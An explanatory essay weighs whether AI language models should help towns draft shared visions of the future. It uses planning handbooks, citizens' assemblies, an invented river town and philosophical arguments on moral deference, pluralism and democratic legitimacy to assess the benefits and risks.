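# Should AI systems help draft visions of a good future for society?

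## What a shared vision of the future is and where AI can help write one

In planning, a vision is a written account of the future a community wants, meant to guide later decisions. The American Planning Association's *Visioning*, a 2008 briefing for town planners, gives 20 to 25 years as the usual horizon and 40 or 50 as an occasional one. Monroe, a small city in Wisconsin, looked only ten years ahead and described its town square in the present tense, with Victorian buildings, Swiss festivals and the smell of fresh popcorn. UW-Madison Extension's *Community Visioning Exercise/Workshop* (2025) offers the Monroe text to other towns as a model.

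Towns want a shared vision because many separate bodies shape how a town develops. A handbook from the State of Maine gives the example of a sewer district laying pipes for houses in the same area where the conservation committee is buying land for a nature preserve and the planning board is approving a car dealership. The handbook recommends a comprehensive plan, based on the town's vision, to make land-use rules and public construction fit together.

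A scenario describes one way the future could go, whether or not anyone wants it. Planners use scenarios to test a vision or to widen it. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide from the British Government Office for Science, sets out a common method in which a group picks two important, independent uncertainties, draws them as crossing axes, and describes daily life in each quadrant. One project on British society in 2050 used economic growth and technical progress as one axis and social cohesion and trust as the other. Its four scenarios included "Slow Lane Society" and "Atomised Society".

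Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen to others and may change their minds before deciding. Deliberation makes a visioning process different from a survey, even one with the same questions. UW-Madison Extension quotes Maine's planners, who point out that people in a group often end up supporting an idea that none of them had beforehand.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot to reflect the population. Members learn about a subject, deliberate and make recommendations, usually over several weekends. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies and similar forums, counts more than 1,000 of them worldwide (*How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, 2026).

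A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can write, summarise and converse. In training, as Sharoff (2026) explains in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, the model learns to predict the next word. The training text for GPT-3, an early model, ran to about 500 billion words, which would take a person some 56,000 years to read. Developers then train the model further towards answers that human raters prefer, and add rules against certain kinds of output. The resulting model writes fluently in almost any style, but this process doesn't guarantee that what it writes is true, and some of its habits come from the developers' choices.

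### How communities write visions without AI

A steering committee often does most of the work of writing a town's vision. WeConservePA, a conservation organisation in Pennsylvania, recommends a committee of residents, business owners, officials and members of community groups. If the town can afford a consultant, the consultant advises the committee on growth scenarios, funding and how to get people to take part. In the process that Vermont Community Forestry (2022) describes, volunteers keep a survey open for four to six weeks, leave paper copies at the general store and the library, analyse the answers together with the results of a public workshop, and then draft the vision themselves.

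A workshop can be much quicker. UW-Madison Extension allots two hours and considers 40 to 60 people ideal. Everyone answers five questions in full sentences, such as what the town should be known for. Each table lists all its answers without criticism and agrees on three favourites per question. Tables with the same theme then merge and choose three again, and the room compares the top answers. UW-Madison Extension suggests that either a volunteer "wordsmith" or AI such as ChatGPT or Copilot then turn these answers into prose. If the answers are already on a laptop, the AI can produce the text before people go home. So using AI to draft local visions is already ordinary practical advice. The American Planning Association is wary of the pace, with or without AI. It advises against drafting a vision in a single day and says most processes take from a few months to a year.

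The most elaborate way to write a shared vision is through a citizens' assembly. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a research report on the country's first national assembly, describes how 104 members met on eight weekends between October 2019 and December 2020. Their first question was what kind of country they were seeking to build. Recruiters picked households at random, interviewed people on the doorstep and filled quotas for age, gender, education, attitudes and other traits. Members heard evidence on values, tax and sustainability, then drafted and voted on a vision and 60 recommendations.

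Drafting by people also has faults. The Scottish Government's researchers reported that unclear procedures for proposing and reviewing vision statements made some of the Scottish members suspicious, and one organiser called the work on the vision "probably the weakest part of the Assembly". Members were happier with the later stages, and 92% agreed in the survey that the process for settling the recommendations was fair.

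Getting a representative group to take part is harder. The American Planning Association lists young people, people on low incomes, minorities and disabled people among those who seldom come to public meetings. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2018), Einstein, Palmer and Glick coded thousands of comments about housing from planning and zoning meetings and matched the speakers to voter records. The speakers were more likely to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners, and they opposed new housing far more than the general public did. Meetings about building proposals may attract more objectors than visioning meetings do, but the study shows that when the people who attend are unrepresentative, the views they express can be too. When such meetings moved online, speakers were still older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than local voters.

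Official language keeps others away. Sharoff reports that between 92% and 96% of the sentences in a test on European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. The test was part of a project for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants.

Natural Resources Wales, the Welsh environment agency, tried to get round these limits by combining methods for a 2050 vision of the natural environment. Audit Wales (2024) records that more than 3,000 people took part in the first phase through surveys, webinars and focus groups. Natural Resources Wales then ran a second phase for audiences the first had missed, and an assembly of 50 people developed the shared vision over three sessions. The agency still wrote in *Natur a Ni / Nature and Us* (2024) that it is very difficult to make such work truly representative.

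Cost is another limit. The Scottish Government's final account puts the cost of the Scottish assembly at £0.938 million, or about £9,000 per member. It came in under budget mainly because the pandemic moved half the meetings online. The British procurement site Find a Tender lists the contract for the Welsh assembly at £59,984 before tax, or about £1,200 per member. Česnulaitytė, writing for the OECD, gives a range of €13,000 to €1.8 million for processes of this kind. They are also rare. The OECD tracked 716 across 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, about sixteen a year.

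More money would not fully solve the problem, because people can only discuss things properly in small groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler and Evans, 2026) describes a "trilemma" between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality, in which improving one often weakens another. A survey can reach thousands of people, but they don't discuss the questions with each other. Members of an assembly can discuss an issue well, but nearly everyone else is left out. Anyone can attend an open meeting, but the same people tend to come each time.

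Few towns will ever pay for a citizens' assembly, so for most of them the realistic alternative to using AI is a committee with a survey, or an evening workshop. AI should be judged against those.

### Five tasks for AI

Ferrisford is an invented river town of 18,000 people. Its council wants a vision for 2050 and has one planner, a small survey budget and a subscription to a language model. Residents disagree mainly about the riverside, where an old paper mill stands empty. Some want houses there, some want a park, and a few dozen want the mill's jobs back.

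The council could begin by using the model to interview people about their hopes. Residents could answer by phone or text, in their own language, even after a night shift. Suppose a father writes that he wants his children to be able to stay in Ferrisford. A paper form would record only that, but the model follows up with a question about whether he means cheaper houses or better jobs. The words are still his, and the model is doing little more than a clerk with a questionnaire would, but if he was thinking of the school, the question has led him away from it. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the developers of a reflection tool for assemblies in Japan, concedes in a passage that DemocracyNext quotes that the order of questions and the language of summaries matter.

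When officials use AI to group and display large numbers of free-text opinions, the practice is called broad listening. A facilitator told DemocracyNext that grouping ideas into themes "is the heart of the process", and governments readily give this job to AI. Tools for it are among the most widespread in the 50 cases from 22 countries reviewed in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), and Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI summaries for a 25-year plan. These summaries can leave out what some residents asked for. Suppose a planner receives four thousand answers, which would take weeks to read, and a model summarises them overnight under twelve themes. Eleven people asked for the old ferry to run again, but the model files their answers under "transport" with eight hundred complaints about buses. Every line of the summary is accurate, yet it does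 not mention the ferry. A human summariser might have done the same, but residents could have watched that person sort notes on a whiteboard and objected.

Next the council wants sentences that both sides of the riverside dispute can sign. An AI mediator, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, does this work by using a group's opinions to draft statements its members might jointly endorse. Here the model drafts "In 2050 the riverside is green, lively and open to all," a sentence nobody in Ferrisford wrote. It could be common ground that the residents had missed, or it could be so vague that everyone can sign it while still disagreeing about houses. Residents can strike the sentence out, but if they keep it, the model has written part of their vision.

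With scenarios, the model also supplies the raw material. The council asks for four versions of Ferrisford in 2050 and receives a flooded town, a commuter suburb, a cluster of solar firms and a slow decline. Unlike the themes and the riverside sentence, these scenarios need not start from anything a resident said, yet they set the range of futures people will now hope for and worry about. If none of them includes a working mill, its supporters have to argue for adding one. Planners use scenarios because a good set can open up a discussion, but DemocracyNext raises the concern that a model may narrow the range of futures while making it look broad.

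Finally, the model could stand in for people who are absent. Hardly any teenagers answered the survey, and people who will be born in 2040 could not, so the council has the model write down what both groups would want. The model is then supplying the hopes themselves, and Ferrisford has no real answers to compare them with. An AI system that takes part in a deliberation on behalf of a person or group is called an AI delegate. DemocracyNext notes that some firms go further and build whole synthetic populations from behavioural data, which clients can question without gathering any people. The council could still go to the school and ask the teenagers, but somebody has to guess what the children of 2040 would want, and until now people have made those guesses.

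These uses range from the questionnaire, where the model helps residents say something, to the invented teenager, where it says it for them. The order is only rough, because it also matters what people do with the output. A council that reads a draft aloud and lets residents rewrite it leaves them more of the authorship than one that publishes an automatic summary unread. DemocracyNext makes a similar distinction. Participants lose almost nothing when transcription and translation are automated, and only a little when they can correct an automatic first summary, but handing over the work of making sense of a discussion removes what made it deliberation.

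Researchers and practitioners have proposed many smaller jobs as well. Across the life of a citizens' assembly there are eleven main ones:

| Phase | Possible uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Throughout | Translation |
| Recruitment and planning | Grouping public input to help set the agenda |
| Learning | Simplifying and summarising materials; suggesting questions for speakers; answering members' questions |
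| Deliberation and decision | Facilitating discussion; measuring its quality; playing devil's advocate; combining the results of many groups; drafting consensus statements |
| Follow-up | Explaining the results to different audiences |

Most of these support the members' work without supplying the final text, but some still carry risk. For example, a model that answers members' questions can mislead them through errors or political bias well before drafting begins. An assembly usually discusses a policy question among people who are present, and the eleven don't separately include generating scenarios or standing in for absent people. Those two tasks are the closest to authorship, and generating scenarios, at least, is a normal part of writing a vision.

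### The promise, the worries and the evidence

The promised benefit of using AI is that a town could hear from thousands of people instead of dozens, including those who never come to meetings or do not write the way officials do.

One worry is homogenization, in which people's ideas become more alike because many of them use the same or similar AI systems. Ferrisford's vision might then come out much like everyone else's. Another is developer influence, in which choices made by the company that trained or configured the model affect the draft. A third is that the process may lack legitimacy. A process is legitimate if it gives people reason to accept its result even when they disagree with it, and residents may see no such reason if they believe a machine wrote their vision.

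The evidence consists of ethical and democratic arguments, controlled experiments, tests of the models, workshop studies, public deployments and surveys. Most of it concerns policy questions, and only a small part deals with visions. The groups in the best-known experiment on AI-drafted statements discussed subjects such as immigration and universal childcare, as Sharoff recounts. The OECD's cases come from participation in policymaking, where governments have mostly adopted AI ad hoc or in pilots. These findings apply only partly to visions. A policy question often comes with options that people can accept or refuse, but a vision has to be written from scratch, so whoever writes the first draft has a large say in what follows.

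## Ethical arguments about who should imagine a good future

Philosophers have long debated whether some futures are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks. How much it matters who writes the first draft of a vision depends partly on the answer. If some futures are better in this sense, a town might reasonably look for the best adviser it can get, human or AI. If a good future is simply the one residents want, an adviser can add little beyond listening carefully to them.

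### Is there anything to get right?

Suppose the model in Ferrisford uses the residents' answers to draft a sentence for the 2050 vision: "On the riverside, homes for young families come before a park."

Moral realists hold that there are objective moral facts, which people can discover or miss. For a realist, the sentence is true or false, much as a claim about flood risk is, and the model could help the town find out which. It is hard to say whether the model would be a good adviser. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* points out that the leading models already sort safe requests from unsafe ones for millions of users, and treats this as evidence of real skill at one kind of moral reasoning. Weighing homes against a park is another kind, and Ferrisford could not check the model's answer the way engineers can check a flood forecast against the next flood.

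Even a moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts, need not defer to the model. The philosopher Sarah McGrath asks why, if moral facts are like other facts, people feel uneasy about taking them from an expert. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that the unease is about deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself. On that view, before deferring to the model, the council would need some reason to think it is better placed than residents to judge what the riverside is for.

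For constructivists, the right answer is the one people would reach by reasoning together under fair conditions. John Rawls, the best known of them, asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A model can't look this answer up, but it can help people reason toward it. It might prompt homeowners to consider whether they would still want the park if they were renting, or list the objections to the sentence that nobody has answered. Constructivists could disagree about whether the town could skip the meeting if a model were good enough to predict what residents would agree to after a fair discussion. It could if hypothetical agreement is enough, but not if residents must actually agree.

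Other philosophers think that ideals express preferences, so the sentence about homes only voices what some residents want. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate about taking moral claims from others, Hills (2013) notes that if a moral judgement merely expresses a personal attitude, there seems to be no reason to trust anyone else's. The model's role should then be to record how many people want homes, how many want the park and how strongly they feel.

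Even if an AI system only records people's wishes, somebody has to choose a rule for combining conflicting wishes into one sentence, and an accurate record preserves people's mistakes. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a paper on AI systems that help people with moral questions, warns that a system working from the user's own principles can become an echo chamber. Suppose a resident wants the park only because he thinks outsiders would get all the homes, but the council plans to reserve them for locals. A system that only recorded his wish would not correct that belief.

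The council can start without settling any of this. People on every side can accept a model that records hopes accurately and raises objections. They disagree about a model that recommends a future, so this use needs its own defence. The main argument against it is about what happens to people who accept a moral claim on someone else's word.

### Taking a moral claim on trust

Hills begins with someone who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat, asks a friend and simply believes the answer. Nobody would object to this if the question were whether animals can suffer. But many philosophers think people ought to make up their own minds about moral questions, even when the friend is reliable and they would gain knowledge by trusting her.

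Hills explains this with the idea of moral understanding, which takes more than knowing that something is right. People who understand why an action is right can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also work out the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. They learn this by practice, as they learn to swim, so a friend can't teach it just by telling them what is right. Hills thinks moral understanding matters because people who have it can judge new cases and act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but on this account his action has no moral worth.

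Residents need this kind of understanding because a vision is supposed to guide decisions that nobody foresaw. Suppose a vision puts family homes first because the local school is losing pupils, and in 2035 a developer proposes student flats and a small park. Residents who know the reason for the priority can see that student flats would not help the school. Residents who took the wording from the model would not have that reason to judge the plan by.

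The objection loses most of its force if residents question the draft's sentence about homes, ask what it is based on and rewrite it, but not if they just glance at the draft and approve it. Hills distinguishes trusting a claim from taking advice, where the listener weighs what she hears, and thinks that talking a problem through with others exercises moral understanding. Kenneth Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that people can even gain understanding from testimony when speaker and listener cooperate.

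Some evidence suggests that people give AI advice little scrutiny. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments in Britain on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep an agreement to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, with 189 people, advice from GPT-4o had as much effect when participants thought an AI had written it as when they thought a philosopher had, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable. In the second, 490 people first tried an AI adviser that the researchers had made either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. The researchers detected no difference in how much the two versions' later advice influenced people.

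The third experiment, with 663 people, compared selfish advice with sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice without reasons moved answers about seven points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and sensible reasons worked no better. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient, moved answers about seven points away from selfishness. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result and concludes that chatbots give their developers considerable power over users' moral judgements.

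These results don't transfer directly to a town meeting. Each participant answered alone, about someone else's laptop, and the advice "without reasons" still mentioned both prices, which is most of the argument for selling online. Someone who wants the mill reopened will read a draft about the riverside more closely than participants read that advice. But a council shouldn't assume that people will weigh reasons just because they are printed under each sentence. It could ask a few residents to explain a sentence in their own words and apply it to a situation the sentence doesn't mention, which is close to Hills's account of understanding.

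Other philosophers think the worry about deference is overstated. Hills retells Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. Jones thinks Peter should believe the women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he can't see why. David Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, argues that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, so they sometimes have to defer to someone more likely to be right. Paulina Sliwa, in Hills's summary, attributes the apparent oddness of moral deference to the examples philosophers choose, some of which involve questions so disputed that nobody counts as reliable. Sliwa's defence does little to support deferring to a model that recommends a future, since residents disagree this deeply about the riverside.

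Deferring may also be second best without being wrong. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, accepts that people who can't easily work out a moral truth should perhaps almost always defer, but thinks it may still be better to reach that truth without deferring. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly replies to Hills that even if testimony doesn't give people understanding, they wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it.

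Jones and Schroeter (2014) offer the defence that best fits a shared vision, in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*. They consider groups that have to decide together although no member understands every consideration. In their example, a dean on a hiring committee can't see why the philosophers rate one candidate's work so highly, and threatens to block the appointment. The dean thinks he is being conscientious, but Jones and Schroeter think he trusts his own judgment too much, and they expect people in dominant positions to be prone to this. The same could happen in Ferrisford if a wheelchair user says that a wild, unpaved riverbank would shut her out of the town's best public space, and a keen walker refuses to count this until he finds it compelling himself.

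It is less clear that anyone should defer to a language model in this way. The wheelchair user has tried to get along the riverbank, while the model has only text about people like her. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* reports the philosopher Robert Sparrow's view that people with moral authority can stand behind their words and a model can't. A model can still summarise her point for a meeting she could not attend, provided the summary makes clear that a resident made it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), which is about fields with recognised experts, defends a "total evidence" approach that could also apply to what the model itself adds. Under this approach, readers weigh an AI's output together with everything else they know and don't let it replace their own reasons.

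### Should a town have one ideal?

Even residents who understand a vision thoroughly could be wrong to want only one. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1988) argues that some genuine goods conflict, so no society can have all of them. He calls the idea of a perfect whole, in which all good things coexist, "conceptually incoherent". A society may have to limit some people's liberty to feed the hungry and house the homeless, and any such choice may bring a loss that nothing can make up for. The same problem arises on a small scale at the Ferrisford riverside, where a vision that includes homes, a park and mill jobs on the same few acres hides the need to choose among them.

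In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), Berlin says that when people agree on ends, only technical questions about means remain, which experts or machines could settle, but that disagreements about ends are political. On this reasoning, a model drafting a vision can properly estimate how many homes would fit on the mill site, but it can't settle whether homes matter more than the park. Fluent drafting makes that political choice easy to miss, because a phrase like "green, lively and open to all" suggests that nobody loses anything.

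In *Utopia and Violence*, Karl Popper (1948) rejects the idea that rational politics has to start from a blueprint of the ideal society. Popper argues that people cannot choose between ultimate ends scientifically, so those with rival blueprints can't always settle the matter by argument. Reaching the ideal would also take a long time, and the plan makes sense only if the aim stays the same throughout, which gives the planners a motive to use their power to suppress criticism and competing aims. Popper advised fighting definite evils such as poverty and disease, because people who suffer from them can describe them, and others can agree about them more easily than about an ideal.

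A town vision is very different from the regimes Popper feared, because Ferrisford's council faces elections, can't silence anyone, and is planning only for a riverside and some bus routes. Popper also said that he had no objection to political ideals as such, and he thought an international court and police force worth attempting. His advice would still change the questions a model puts to residents. If asked what makes life hard now, they might mention damp flats and the last bus, and agree on these fairly quickly. But the council can't work out what to build from a list of evils. After it has dealt with the damp flats, the mill site will still be empty and people will still want different things there.

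One answer to both philosophers is that a vision can stay open to dispute and revision. The council can publish it with the disagreements left in, review it every five years and let residents throw parts out. Popper also argued, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, that nobody can predict the course of society, because knowledge affects how society develops and nobody can know today what people will discover later. A vision for 2050 will need revising for that reason alone.

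Popper, however, did not think that changing the aim along the way could save a blueprint for a whole society, because the steps already taken may lead away from the new aim. The same problem can arise with a riverside. Even if residents revise their vision for it, they can't get the mill back after the council has knocked it down. Keeping a vision open therefore depends on making early decisions that leave later choices available.

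In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a society's values depend partly on accidents of history, with the abolition of slavery as his main example, and that values can then persist for centuries. He calls this "lock-in". Advanced AI could make it permanent, because a system that pursues its makers' goals need not age or die. Nobody should be confident that today's values are right, so MacAskill would put off irreversible choices and keep many different ways of life going, which lets people compare them and change their minds. He accepts that a society may have to fix a few rules to keep everything else open.

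A vision for one river town can't lock in anybody's values for long. Thousands of towns drafting with the same two or three models might come closer to doing so if AI does make ideas more alike, which experiments would need to test. Keeping options open also has drawbacks, since leaving the mill site empty until people are surer about it is hard on families who need homes now. The argument for keeping options open is strongest against choices that nobody can undo. It also gives the council a reason to ask the model for several conflicting visions, with the losses in each spelled out, before asking for one that pleases everyone.

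### Imagining the future as a civic skill

Drafting a vision also affects the people who take part. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, which sets out DemocracyNext's case on technology in assemblies, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that assemblies are valuable partly because they train abilities that democracy needs and that weaken without use. They describe seven of these "muscles" and, for each, give uses of AI that would replace it and uses that would strengthen it.

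| Capacity | AI that substitutes for it | AI that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection: examining one's own values | A chatbot that infers a person's position from demographic data | Questions before a meeting that bring out tensions in a person's views |
| Reasoning: testing evidence and expertise | Ready-made conclusions | Podcasts or videos based on long information packs |
| Dialogue: listening and giving reasons | A polished argument that a participant presents as their own | Live translation and captions |
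| Vulnerability: sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | Software that softens harsh language | Alerts when a group has passed over a strong objection |
| Collaboration: reaching a shared judgement | A finished summary presented as "what you said" | A rough summary for the group to correct |
| Imagination: picturing futures in enough detail to discuss them | Futures that the model supplies | Precedents, simulations and questions |
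| Facilitation: guiding a group fairly | An automatic moderator that decides who speaks when | Private prompts that help a new facilitator |

The distinction comes from the scientist David Krakauer. People who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, so the abacus strengthened the skill. If an ability fades once the tool is gone, the tool was a substitute. Researchers could test this, but they haven't done so for many of these tools, and Chwalisz and colleagues say they have to reason "deductively" about whether each one strengthens a skill or replaces it. They also worry that if assemblies come to rely on models from a few companies, a price rise or a political dispute could disrupt the assemblies' work, whereas people who have kept the skills could carry on.

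They allow for exceptions. A calculator may weaken mental arithmetic but still open up harder mathematics, and some substitutes may be worth accepting in some settings. They have no single answer for when a tool produces a clearly better recommendation that participants understand but could not have written themselves. Those participants would have much of what Hills asks for but would lack practice at coming up with ideas.

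The paper starts from the premise that most adults, regardless of AI, are out of practice at sustained imaginative work, and that popular culture offers them only a few ready-made futures, such as technological paradise or collapse. People who ask a model what the future could look like and then discuss its answer skip that imaginative work, and may also end up with the narrower range of futures that DemocracyNext warns of.

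Chwalisz and colleagues see three better uses. People can use a model like a big thesaurus, to find precedents and ideas from other places and periods. Ferrisford, for example, could ask what other towns have done with old paper mills. AI can also help people trace the effects of a change through a complex system, such as how five hundred new homes would affect traffic, school places and flood water. This might need systems that search towards a goal instead of predicting the next word. Finally, people can use AI to raise questions about missing evidence, absent points of view or the group's assumptions.

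The paper qualifies all three. Models still make up citations, and a tool that finds precedents competes with people's own ability to find and check sources. Showing people alternatives is also close to handing them a finished future. Chwalisz and colleagues think that a tool which returns three "scenario options" is already closer to an oracle than a thesaurus. That would count against the four scenarios Ferrisford's council ordered, however different they looked. They also argue that a group without AI might have proposed something bolder, as might a group that had spent the money on artists or new kinds of facilitation.

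Imagining a good future may be valuable in itself or only for its results. If residents spend three evenings writing a vision and a model happens to produce the same text in a minute, the evenings still add something, but most of it is practical. The residents understand the text better, feel that it is theirs and can rewrite it in 2035. Chwalisz and colleagues mostly argue this way, because they value these abilities for the sake of a resilient democracy. Someone could go further and say that imagining a future together is part of a good life, as singing in a choir is, even if a recording sounds better.

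That seems right for people who enjoy it, but it is a weak reason to expect someone who works nights to give up three evenings, and it offers nothing to residents who never get to take part. If a committee of eight would otherwise write a town's vision, most residents would have no part in imagining it. Using an AI model to phone everyone about their hopes may get more of them to try imagining a good future.

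Chwalisz and colleagues argue by analogy that AI narrows imagination, and cite no study of that effect. Their nearest evidence is Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that people did worse at mathematics and reading comprehension after using AI for only ten minutes and then losing access to it. They describe the wider evidence on "cognitive debt" as not yet fully established. These findings may not apply to imagination. A maths problem usually has one answer, so nothing is left to do once the model has given it, but a picture of a future town can prompt people to imagine others, and seeing a strange one sometimes leads them to better ideas. The comparison to a "muscle" also makes the claim sound more settled than it is, because muscles are well known to waste without exercise. One of the four authors, Jorim Theuns, runs Dembrane, a company whose software the paper uses as an example of AI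 that strengthens collaboration and imagination, and the paper discloses his role.

The claim could still be true, and researchers could test it in two parts. The first is whether groups that see AI-written futures then propose a narrower range of their own, which is the subject of experiments on homogenization. The second is whether people who use such tools get worse at imagining without them. Chwalisz and colleagues call for studies that follow participants over time, with interviews, surveys and observation, to find out how different processes affect each ability. Meanwhile, a cautious council can have residents write down their own futures before anyone sees the model's. This would take about half an hour and give the council something to compare with the model's version.

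## Arguments from democratic theory for and against AI help

Even if the people who write Ferrisford's vision understand every word of it, their neighbours can still ask why they should accept it. Most of the town will not have taken part in writing it, and some will have wanted something else. This is the problem of legitimacy. It is separate from the question of whether residents do accept the vision, which surveys can answer.

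In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part and governments responding to them. Throughput legitimacy comes from a process that is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work. Schmidt and Wood write about the European Union, but a resident of Ferrisford could also ask who took part in creating a vision, how the process ran and how good the result is.

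Scholars often assume that good results can offset low participation, or that bad results matter little if citizens approved the policy. Schmidt and Wood say that a well-run process can't offset either problem, but a badly run one can cast doubt on both participation and results. If a council used AI to interview nine thousand residents but nobody could explain how their answers became a draft, the high turnout would add much less to the draft's legitimacy.

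### Who takes part

The best argument for AI help is that it could let more people participate. Deliberative democrats think that laws are legitimate only if they result from public discussion in which everyone can take part as an equal. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Hélène Landemore accepts this view but thinks such discussion works only up to a limit of somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. She asks whether AI could help include everyone else.

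Her main example is the Great National Debate, which the French government held over two months in 2019 in response to the Yellow Vest protests. There were about 10,000 local meetings, and an official website collected 1.9 million contributions. Landemore estimates that 1.5% of the population took part directly. Retired people, men and supporters of President Macron were overrepresented at the local meetings. Few of the working-class people from the edges of cities who had started the protests attended. People who posted on the website could not discuss anything with each other. The organisers also had no good way to combine the results of the meetings with the web posts and the 18,847 books of grievances filled in at town halls.

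Landemore thinks the most promising part was the 21 assemblies of about 100 randomly chosen people each. Twelve of 18 assemblies separately concluded that France needed a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. Landemore therefore imagines a country running thousands of assemblies and reshuffling their members between rounds until people stop hearing new arguments. She suggests that 10 to 15% of the population might be enough to count as mass deliberation, although she calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. In Ferrisford that would mean 1,800 to 2,700 people, or 36 to 54 assemblies of 50.

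One planner couldn't run fifty assemblies, so Landemore would have AI facilitate discussions, translate, check facts and group arguments. AI could also detect when conversations start repeating themselves, or pass a promising idea from one assembly to the others. She warns that the ideas that spread fastest between assemblies may be hostile to immigrants or minorities, and suggests that an ethics committee monitor this sharing. Her overall answer in the published version, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, is "a qualified yes".

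AI might also help people who do come to a meeting but struggle to be heard. Sharoff points out that deliberation rewards those who can argue convincingly, so it can reinforce existing inequalities of power. A language model could help a former mill worker put his case in the form officials expect.

An AI system could turn thousands of written opinions into a detailed picture of what a population wants. Landemore considers this valuable, but only as a possible starting point, because people have not yet exchanged reasons for their opinions. On its own, this kind of broad listening increases participation but not deliberation.

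Some critics reject the approach as "technosolutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for treating political problems as technical ones. They think the main problem with citizens' assemblies is that people take part as separate individuals, without the parties, unions and campaign groups that give ordinary people power. In their view, adding AI does not fix this, and it gives the few large companies that own the models a role in public life. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, similarly criticises an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys instead of deliberation. Reber helps direct a project on using language models for civic participation, so he does not oppose AI, but he wants designers to start from democratic principles.

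The critics have a point about power. The few dozen people in Ferrisford who want the mill's jobs back could form a group, protest outside the town hall and bargain for a training centre, but in a summary of four thousand survey answers they make up about 1%. The council can, however, interview residents and negotiate with organised groups in addition to running the survey. In a town where a committee of eight would otherwise write the vision, giving up AI would not produce a mass movement. The objection is stronger when a government uses a consultation to avoid negotiating with people who are already organised.

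### How the process runs

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, argue that AI can also make discussion better. They identify four kinds of "friction" in online deliberation:

- Cognitive: people can't keep track of a long technical debate with many participants.
- Social: people believe their opponents are more extreme than they are.
- Platform design: unlimited commenting lets a few people dominate.
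- Market incentives: companies that sell advertising profit from divisive content.

Enríquez and colleagues want AI to reduce these frictions under four principles: it should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality, and add to active citizenship without replacing it. The last principle limits how much time AI should save. They want AI to make information easier to get, but not to shorten the work of understanding other people's views, because that work is how people come to change their minds.

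Their argument about scale depends on three tasks that a model can do: prompting people to reflect before they join a discussion, synthesising thousands of contributions, and moderating. Each additional participant takes up more staff time when humans do this work, but adds mainly a computing cost when AI does it. Enríquez and colleagues report that the cost of running a model at a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

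The evidence for reflection includes an experiment by Enríquez in which a model asked people to argue for their own positions and added no information. People became less extreme. Their arguments did not get better, so the change seems to have come from considering other perspectives more. They also felt as much in control as people in the comparison conditions. Enríquez and colleagues accept that results like this come from carefully designed settings and don't show that such tools already work reliably elsewhere.

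Enríquez and colleagues say that none of the three tasks requires AI to make judgements on people's behalf. This is hard to believe about synthesis. When the model in Ferrisford filed requests for the old ferry under "transport", it judged that they belonged with complaints about buses. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, note that any summary selects and combines views, and that at the extreme, summarising becomes a way of making a decision. Enríquez and colleagues themselves cite research by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the input. A more convincing claim would be that people can check and overrule the AI's judgements, but this is true only if the organisers give them the means.

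Enríquez and colleagues make a more useful distinction between AI that finds agreement in what people have written and AI that generates a consensus statement, which they think risks replacing deliberation. On this view, Ferrisford could use a model to find that supporters of both the homes and the park had asked for a riverside path. It should be more careful with a generated statement like "green, lively and open to all", which nobody had asked for.

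Accountability is missing from their four principles. They argue that it helps enforce commitments but doesn't determine what those commitments should be. That is true, but a town also needs to enforce its commitments. Schmidt and Wood use a definition of accountability that requires someone to give information about what they did, others to discuss it, and the possibility of reward or punishment. If a resident asks why the draft puts homes before a park, a model can produce an explanation, although it may not reflect how the model arrived at the sentence. But nobody can vote the model out or discipline it. Lazar and Manuali add that the biases of many human summarisers tend to cancel out, while a single model can repeat the same bias across a huge number of cases.

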